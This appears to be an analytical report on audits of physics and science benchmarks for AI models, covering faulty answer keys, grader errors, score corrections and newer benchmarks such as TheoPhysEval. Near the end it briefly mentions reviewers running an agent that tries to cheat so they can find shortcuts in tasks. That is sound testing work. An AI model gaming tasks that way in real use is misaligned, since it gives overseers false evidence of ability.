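Model errors make up 6% of the total, but the total combines two ways of counting. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a faulty question counts as an error even if the model gave the answer the question's writer intended. The auditors also had no record of which answers the original graders had rejected for these two benchmarks, so they could not count grader errors. On the other four benchmarks, all 250 cases were rejected answers, and 12 of them (5%) were model errors.

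A failure on a defective question counted as a benchmark error even if the model had also made a mistake, so the table omits those mistakes. The 5% is therefore the share of failures caused by model error alone, and the model's physics may have been wrong more often than that. Sous and colleagues report that the model's solution was correct in many of the cases with a wrong answer key, but they do not say how many.

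### A rope, four stars and a honeycomb

One PHYBench problem shows how a grader can reject a correct answer. Three identical balls of weight P lie on a smooth surface, touching one another, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. The lines from the top centre to the lower ones make an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3) and whose sine is 1/√3. The three lower balls hold up the top one with a force N each, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a force N/√3, or P/(3√2). The two stretches of rope that leave each ball pull it inwards with a combined force √3 T, so

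T = P/(3√6)

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The answer key has √6P/18, which is the same quantity, about 0.136P, with the square root moved to the top of the fraction. PHYBench's grading program scores a formula by how much editing it would need to match the key, and it gave the model's answer a zero.

Such errors affected some models more than others. Under the original grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% on PHYBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5%. After the audit, both scored about 90%.

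The PRISM-Physics program did even worse. It gave zero to a four-part answer about a diver that matched the key except in details such as writing x(t) instead of x. Its verdicts also varied oddly between runs. In the single-attempt run that the auditors used, it accepted 26 of 100 answers. In a separate run with four attempts per question, it accepted 13% on average, and only 24 questions had any accepted answers.

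An HLE-Physics question about four stars has a wrong answer key. One observer sees the same angle between every pair of stars. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The solver must find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ and θ₃₄ are the angles the second observer sees between star 4 and stars 1 and 3.

In relativity, changing the observer multiplies 1 − cos θ for a pair of stars by one factor for each star. The first observer sees equal angles, so the ratio is simply star 1's factor divided by star 3's. Using star 2 in place of star 4 gives the same ratio, and the angles to star 2 are known:

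(1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + 1/√2) = 2 − √2

The model's answer was about 0.59. The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. According to the auditor, the question's writer had the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

The typical fault in CritPt was a gap in the problem statement. Challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins at the corners of a honeycomb each interact with three neighbours. Solvers are given an interaction strength of 1 and must find the number of lowest-energy states, how many of them are "flux-free", and their energy to three decimal places, but the problem statement does not include the formula for the energy.

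Some physicists write that formula with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so every energy is a quarter as large with spin operators. A solver who finds −8 units with Pauli matrices would find −2 with spin operators. The two counts are the same in both conventions, but CritPt gives credit only if every part of an answer matches, so a solver who uses the wrong convention gets no credit for the challenge. The auditor fixed the problem by adding the formula written with Pauli matrices.

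### What the corrected scores count

After the audit, Sous and colleagues excluded the faulty questions from HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. In the other two benchmarks, they were able to repair 29 of the 30 faulty CMT questions and 19 of the 21 faulty CritPt challenges. They then reran the models and had an AI judge compare the answers with the key.

This removed 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions and left 116. If a correct solution never matches a faulty key, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 116/202, or 57%, on the original set. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 47.3% looks much better compared with 57% than with 100%.

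The model's corrected score of 78.7% on 116 questions amounts to about 91 right answers. That is 45% of the original 202 questions, close to the 47.3% first measured. The score rose because the auditors removed questions the model had failed, not because it answered more questions correctly.

This is a fair correction if those questions were faulty, but it does not show how the model would do on them once repaired. The model's score on the full set could range from 45%, if it solved none of the 86, to 88%, if it solved them all.

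The same calculation for the other benchmarks separates those where the model earned more right answers from those where only the number of questions fell. The last column counts every excluded or unaudited question as a failure:

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions, before and after | Corrected score as a share of all original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 | 79% |
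| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100, 74 | 70% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100, 82 | 76% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 | 45% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 | 86% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 | 68% |

Even under this strict count, the model scores far higher on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics than it originally did, mostly because the new judge accepts equivalent formulas. A model's original score can also exceed the share of questions that passed the audit. On UGPhysics, the model originally scored 83%, although only 82 of the 100 questions passed, so it must sometimes have matched a faulty answer key.

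CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol had tools both times, and the same judge marked its answers. Apart from one dropped question out of 50, only the wording and the answer keys changed, and the score rose by 26 points. One of the repaired questions asks whether a certain correlation between distant spins decays to zero. The model answered no, which was marked wrong against the key but was correct for the question as written, because the correlation levels off above zero. The question's writer had meant the "connected" correlation, which subtracts that constant value. Once the question specified this, the model's answer matched the key.

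On four of the benchmarks, the audit checked only failures, so it may have missed questions with faulty keys that the model happened to match. Of the 116 HLE-Physics questions that survived, it did not examine the 104 that GPT-5.6 Sol had already got right. The effect on the model's score is probably small. If ten of those questions had faulty keys and the model had matched all ten, removing them would lower its score from 78.7% to about 77%.

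The selection matters more for comparisons between models, because it removed faulty questions that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score but kept any that lowered only other models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points after the audit, and the selection may explain some of that growth.

### What the reviewers saw first

The HLE-Physics correction depends heavily on whether the 86 excluded questions were really faulty. They make up 43% of the set. FutureHouse found contradicted answers in only 29% of chemistry and biology questions, but the Yale auditors also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as faults.

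The reviewers for HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics were PhD students who saw the model's answer, the answer key and a preliminary review written by an AI model. A reviewer who reads a fluent derivation and an AI verdict before working on the problem may be inclined to agree with them. Sous and colleagues did not test for this, for example by hiding both from some reviewers.

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same label in 140 (71%). A third review settled the rest. Most of the disagreements were about whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault, and neither label counts as a model error. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases. Even if all 22 had been labeled model errors, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 failures (14%).

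On HLE-Physics, reviewers disagreed on 13 questions about whether the model or the benchmark was wrong. If all 13 questions were sound and the auditors had restored them, the model's corrected score would be about 71% instead of 78.7%, so the correction would be smaller but would not disappear. This range accounts only for recorded disagreements, not for cases where the same AI review misled both reviewers.

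The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was stricter. Reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. For CritPt they had no access to the official answers, so they solved the challenges themselves and compared the model's responses with their own solutions. However, only one reviewer worked on each problem, and reviewers could use AI tools if they verified the results.

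### How much of the CritPt gap comes from tools

CritPt had the largest score increase of the three expert-written benchmarks, but that increase is also the hardest to interpret because several things changed at once. The original score came from Artificial Analysis, which ran all 70 challenges without an agent harness and sent the answers to the official grading server. In the Yale runs, GPT-5.6 Sol worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with tools enabled.

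| Run | Challenges | Tools | Answers checked against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 70, original wording | No | Official key | 32.3% |
| Yale, before repairs | 56, original wording | Yes | Auditors' solutions | 82.6% |
| Yale, after repairs | 54, some reworded | Yes | Auditors' solutions | 87.5% |

The repairs explain very little of the rise, since the model had reached 82.6% before anyone reworded the challenges. The choice of challenges cannot explain it either, because even if all the right answers in the original run had been on the 56 audited challenges, the original score on those would have been only 40%. At least 42 points must come from the tools, the grading or the answer key.

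Sous and colleagues attribute most of the gap to "differences in evaluation" and point to the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That explanation is somewhat incomplete, because access to tools is also a difference in evaluation. In 2025, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* found that being able to run code nearly doubled GPT-5's score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro provides a partial control, because it had no tools in either run. Its CritPt score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, or from about 12 of 70 challenges to about 29 of 54, a gain of 17 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 23 to 47, a gain of nearly 25. If everything except the tools helped both models equally, tools account for about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. This estimate is rough because a stronger model may gain more, or less, from each change, but tools are unlikely to explain all of that gain.

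That leaves the grading. The official server may have rejected many correct answers, or the Yale reviewers may have accepted wrong ones. If a reviewer relied on an AI model that made a mistake, the reviewer could have repeated it in the reference solution, and GPT-5.6 Sol would then get credit for making the same mistake. Submitting the Codex answers to the official server would help show which happened, but Sous and colleagues don't report doing this.

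Two other results make widespread errors by the Yale reviewers unlikely. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the version of CritPt that Anthropic's experts corrected. Models that can run code also do far better on CritPt v2, which uses the benchmark's official grader, than on the original.

### The mistakes that remained

Even on the corrected sets, GPT-5.6 Sol got at most one of four attempts right on 45 of the 462 questions, and 19 of those questions were in HLE-Physics.

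Sometimes the model got the physics right but answered a different question. One problem asks for the sum of three "symmetry factors", numbers assigned to diagrams in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, answering 35/384 instead of 192. Physicists normally divide by these factors when they use such diagrams, so the model may have followed the usual calculation instead of the question.

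It also overlooked special cases that a question allowed. In a CMT question, it agreed that a material would be superconducting, although the question did not rule out the case where electrons cannot move between sites. In that case, electrons can still form pairs but cannot carry a current.

Other failures came from applying a correct principle where it does not hold, much as models did in the altered-problem experiments. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight. The familiar principle is that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, but in all four attempts the model wrongly applied this principle to the places where the fragments landed.

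That fails if the fragments land at different times. Suppose a shell is 20 m up and moving horizontally at 10 m/s when it explodes into equal halves, with g rounded to 10 m/s². Without the explosion, it would land two seconds later, 20 m further on. If the explosion throws one half upwards and the other downwards, each at 15 m/s, the lower half lands after one second, at 10 m, and the upper half after four seconds, at 40 m. The average landing point is therefore 25 m, not 20 m. The centre of mass follows the unbroken shell's path only while both halves are in the air.

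In another problem, three of the four attempts got the sign wrong by copying a minus sign from a published paper, where it was correct for a related quantity.

High scores on questions like these did not carry over to open problems. Sous and colleagues tried GPT-based agents of the kind that had solved open conjectures in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made much less progress than such agents had made in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems. The paper does not list the problems or report how long the agents worked, so this is closer to a report of experience than an experiment.

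One of the best-known AI results near physics fits the same pattern. OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, but 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* explains that physicists had been content with the theory since 1954 and it was mathematicians who needed a proof.

### FrontierMath v2

Benchmarks in other fields can have this many faults too. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems funded by OpenAI, turned out to have errors in 42% of its problems. The estimate at its release was 7%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

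In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Removals were most common in Tier 4, the hardest level, which lost 7 of its 50 problems, compared with 5 of 300 in the easier tiers.

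Every model scored higher on the new version of FrontierMath, and the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On the old version, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Because these scores come from different models, the gap reflects both a better model and a better benchmark. But the auditors corrected 11 problems for every one they removed, so the higher scores cannot come mainly from a smaller set of questions, as they did on HLE-Physics.

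The errors also undermine an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. After repeated runs of GPT-5 and other models, Epoch estimated that the models of the time could together solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, however often they tried. It assumed that no more than 7% of the problems had errors. Since 42% did, some problems that seemed too hard for the models may have been impossible to answer "correctly".

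### SciCode-Verified

Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, ran 12 models on the original and corrected versions of SciCode with the same software and grading rules. Because only the benchmark changed, this comparison avoids most of the doubts about the CritPt result. In SciCode, models must write programs that solve research problems, mostly in the natural sciences. Each problem has several steps, and a model solves the problem only if its code passes the tests for every step.

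The audit of 65 test problems found 263 defects, of which 192 could cause a correct program to fail. One test, for a simulation of the helium atom, passed only programs that drew their random numbers in a particular order. The corrected test checks whether the computed energy is close to the known value. Another test required agreement to about 15 significant digits, more than ordinary computer arithmetic can reliably achieve. Hu and colleagues judged that recognising 150 of the 192 defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

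They removed one problem that had no unique answer and corrected defects in 63 of the other 64. Scores for five of the models were:

| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
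| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |

The 192 defects affected 155 of the 287 steps. If they had always made correct code fail, no model could have scored above 46% on the original steps, but most models did. Many defects were conventions that the problem did not specify, such as a sign, and a model could choose the expected one by luck.

The rankings changed more than they did on FrontierMath. Kimi K3 fell from first place to tenth in the share of steps solved. It led GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points on the original steps but trailed it by 5.9 on the corrected ones. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems, but this is weaker evidence because it had originally led by only one problem. Nearly all the scores come from one run per model, so some of the changes in rank are due to chance.

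The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, and specifying every convention may also make a problem easier. They argue that they added only what a well-posed problem needs. For four models, they traced each of the 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction, so outsiders can check whether any change hinted at the answer.

The main scores also come from the easier of SciCode's two settings, in which each step includes background notes written by an expert. Without the notes, GPT-5.5's score on the corrected problems fell from 90.6% to 65.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 87.5% to 51.6%. In one engineering mathematics problem, the task specified a non-standard form of the equations, which the notes repeated. Without the notes, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all wrote code for the textbook form.

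## TheoPhysEval: unpublished physics problems with web search allowed

A team of physicists released TheoPhysEval, a benchmark of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, in October 2026. AI agents may search the web and run code while solving them. Because the problems are unpublished, a search should turn up only background that a working physicist would also look up, such as a method or a formula, whereas on most hard-science benchmarks it might turn up the answer.

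GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. The first count was lower, but it rose because several of the experts who had supplied the answers found mistakes in their own work.

### How the team collected the problems

Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind coordinated the project. They asked specialists to write the hardest problems they could in their own fields. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished.

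Some problems came from private research notes, but more often a contributor altered a calculation from a recent paper. The team estimates that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. *TheoPhysEval* calls such work "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. The coordinators advised contributors to publish anything important rather than submit it.

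They did not reject problems that AI agents could solve, so no adversarial filter concentrated wrong answer keys in the set.

The team replaced formula answers with numerical ones to avoid relying on an AI judge. One expert asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical light particles) turn into photons inside a solid. The team specified a material that absorbs energy only in amounts of 16.6 eV, and asked for the rate for slow axions of 25 eV and 15 eV. The 15 eV axion does not have enough energy, so its rate should be zero. An agent that puts numbers into a formula without checking this could get that rate wrong.

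The claim that no answer was public relies mainly on the contributors' knowledge of the literature in their own specialties. The paper describes no separate search for the answers. Some contributors used AI tools to solve their problems, and the team says it cannot rule out that this leaked answers. One solution appeared in a paper after the tests.

TheoPhysEval tests whether agents can correctly assemble an answer from existing papers. Its design prevents them only from copying the result. But the team has now put the problems and answers online, so a later agent with web access could find them.

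### A pump for odd and even

One of the problems asks for a "fermion parity pump". The pump acts on a row of sites, each holding one electron or none. In a superconductor, electrons can appear and disappear in pairs, so their number can change, but its parity (whether it is even or odd) stays the same. A parity pump is a cycle of changes that restores the middle of the row but switches the parity at each end.

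The solver has to start from a single occupied site, which is odd. Two occupied sites together are even, so a pair can empty smoothly. The trick is to empty the row using one set of pairs and refill it using another:

| Step | Sites 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Start with every site full | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| Empty the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ |
| Refill the pairs 2–3 and 4–5 | ○ ● ● ● ● ○ |

Sites 1 and 6 have no partner in the last step, so they stay empty, and each end has lost one electron.

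The solver then has to write this cycle as a system with two adjustable parameters. Let μ be the energy of an electron on a site, and let A and B be the strengths of the pairing on alternate links. For a long row, the smallest energy that can disturb the middle is

√(μ² + (A − B)²)

The pump takes μ and A − B around a loop that encloses the point where both are zero. The energy gap vanishes at that point, which physicists call the diabolical point.

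The task is to find the "central charge" there, a number that roughly counts the massless waves the system can carry. When μ = 0 and A = B, the row splits into two independent chains that each contribute ½, so the central charge is 1.

In the last part, the solver must work out what happens to the diabolical point under other permitted changes. If electrons can also hop between neighbouring sites with strength t, the point spreads into a region that stretches from μ = −2t to μ = 2t along the line A = B. Inside this region, the row is in a different phase, a topological superconductor.

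Each step is short, but a solver has to know the terms and either find the construction or reinvent it. The method comes from a May 2026 paper. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved the problem both with and without web access, GLM 5.3 solved it only with web access, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed in both settings. A central charge of 1 is a common value, so this part of the answer is easier to guess than the long decimals many other problems require.

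### Scores with and without the web

The team ran each agent once with web search and once without. Agents could run code both times and had eight hours for most problems.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search | Cost per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 98% | 92% | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 92% | 92% | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 68% | 62% | $1.90 |
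| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 54% | 50% | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 42% | 52% | $6.23 |

The GLM figure is the list price; the team paid less through a subscription.

With search on, the top two agents, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had different results on only three problems, and Astra solved all three. If two equally good agents differed on three problems, one or the other would solve all three a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one of the three only because it kept reaching its output limit, and it solved that problem in the run without search.

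Search also contributed to one of Claude Opus 5.5's failures. A problem about particles in a swirling fluid specified how the particles start moving, but with web access the model used the starting conditions from a related paper instead. Without web access, it used the ones in the problem and got the right answer.

Weaker agents made similar mistakes. One problem adapts a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. The adaptation took one of the original paper's authors about a day. With web access, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas where they no longer apply, much like the models in the altered-problem experiments.

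On average, the five agents solved 35.4 problems with the web and 34.8 without. The team takes this small difference as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. One problem uses notation from a 2016 paper. The team says no human could interpret the notation without looking it up, yet Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem offline. The scores without search therefore do not measure how much the agents worked out for themselves.

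GLM scored better without search mostly by chance. Four of the problems form a chain in which each uses the previous one's results. GLM solved all four without search but failed all four with search after making an early sign error. It solved 22 of the remaining 46 problems without search and 21 with it. Because the four chained problems depend on each other, the benchmark has fewer than 50 independent problems.

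TheoPhysEval grades only final answers. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also scores the parts of a solution. It has 63 problems in which a model must derive published physics results and 43 in which it must work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. Without tools, five models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems with changed conditions. Four of the five solved more of them with tools, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

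### When the model and the answer key disagree

The team first put Astra's score in the "late eighties", according to a post by Raju quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026). *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the team then showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked it to find its own mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

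The team went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own calculations. Each corrected answer agreed with Astra's. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so a rise from the high eighties to 98% means the experts corrected about five answers.

Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that he had written one of the wrong answers. He now has Astra check one of his old papers for errors each day.

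The experts settled these disputes themselves. People with a stake in an answer are more likely to defend it than to give it up, so the experts' admissions of error are good evidence. But an expert who has just read a persuasive argument from an AI model may check the disputed step and miss a mistake elsewhere. Experts can guard against this by repeating the calculation with a different method or testing the result in a special case with a known answer. They can do this even when the model is better at finding the answer, because checking a calculation is usually easier than producing it.

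Rechecking only the disputed answers can favour the model that disputes them. There are five possible cases:

| Expert's answer | Model's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | They match |
| Right | Wrong | The expert rechecks and keeps the answer |
| Wrong | Right | The expert rechecks and corrects the answer |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | The expert rechecks and may find the error |
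| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | They match, and nobody rechecks |

A correct recheck by the expert can raise the model's score but not lower it. If the model made the same mistake as the expert, it keeps the credit, and a competitor that solved the problem correctly loses a point. If this happened on one problem, Astra's true score would be 96% instead of 98%.

The bias is probably small on TheoPhysEval, because two independent mistakes rarely lead to the same long decimal. But mistakes are not always independent. The expert and the model may both rely on the same incorrect published formula, or the expert may have used an AI tool that makes the same mistake as the model. The team does not report rechecking a random sample of the undisputed answers, which would show how often this happens.

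Other models also gained from the corrections whenever they had given the right answer. Raju wrote in a post that "the models, especially Astra" insisted they were right, so the team looked at disputes from more than one model. The paper does not give the number of disputes for each model.

The grading slightly favours the tested agents. After the final runs, the team noticed that two prompts left a convention open, and it widened the answer key to accept the choices those agents had made. For a problem about a series for π, the key covers two values of a number that the prompt doesn't specify. A new agent could reasonably choose a third value, and the automatic grader would mark it wrong.

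No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, with at most five terms and no derivative above the first order. The authors' solution uses derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. They concede that the question may seem unfair, but argue that physicists often have to relax their assumptions to explain imprecise data.

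### Posed problems and research

Before the agents saw a TheoPhysEval problem, a contributor had already made the hardest choices by picking a question worth asking, reducing it to a calculation and confirming that it had an answer. Raju and his colleagues place such a calculation late in the scientific process, after a physicist has built a theory and decided what question to answer with it. A score of 98% is strong evidence that an agent can do the calculation but almost no evidence about the earlier steps, because an agent could earn that score even if it was bad at choosing problems.

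Sous, who led the Yale re-grading, gives an example of what the test leaves out. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, which involves so many strongly interacting electrons that no computer could solve the problem directly. Laughlin guessed a formula for the electrons' collective state from its symmetry and how it should behave in extreme cases, and later won a Nobel Prize for this work. A well-posed version of his problem would have revealed much of his insight.

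The TheoPhysEval team reports two weaknesses it has seen in agents. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher switches to a simpler one that is still interesting, but current agents are poor at this. When asked for new problems, they tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The team has not measured either weakness and notes that other researchers may have had different experiences. Agents have also made little progress on open problems in physics, as the Yale group found when it tried some.

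Raju told Kagan-Kans that he does not plan a second version of the benchmark. He thinks it has reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do, and he does not consider questions about open research an evaluation.

A benchmark can test more open-ended work by keeping the unpublished material but withholding the well-posed question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July 2026, gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. These graders know the problem unusually well, but they might undervalue a good approach that differs from their own. The study's conclusion is the title of an accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, but the study covers only two papers, both about AI.

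### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science tests longer pieces of scientific work. Researchers at Stanford University lead the project, which released its first version in August 2026. Its 70 tasks come from scientists' own research in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. An agent works in a computer environment with data and software, and programs then test the files it produces.

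In one task, the agent sorts 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using a season of satellite images and written rules. In another, it finds a crack in a real mechanical part by comparing measurements with a computer model. GPT-6 Astra used at least 11 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, about 15 times as many as on a TheoPhysEval problem.

The organisers chose the 70 tasks from 920 proposals, and they deliberately kept tasks that the newest models found hard. The launch post from Terminal-Bench names Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the models they used to set the difficulty. These scored 30.0% and 22.4%, partly because of that selection. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a sponsor's page, has newer results, including scores for all five models from TheoPhysEval:

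| Model | TheoPhysEval, with web search | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 12.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 8.1% |

The lower scores do not prove that these tasks are closer to real research, because their organisers, unlike TheoPhysEval's, selected for difficulty. The rise from 30.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 may also overstate the improvement, because the selection put the older model at a disadvantage.

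Snorkel AI gives Astra's score a margin of 3.2 points, apparently calculated by treating three attempts at each of 70 tasks as 210 separate tasks. The true standard error could be as large as 5.6 points, so Astra's 4.8-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.

Reviewers check that each task is solvable by running a reference solution, and look for shortcuts by running an agent that tries to cheat. But the organisers still have to define success in advance for the test to be objective. One astronomy task comes close to asking for a new idea. The agent has to work out why a standard model does not fit some of the data on the early universe, then design an extension that fixes the problem, though it is told to look for a flaw in the model.
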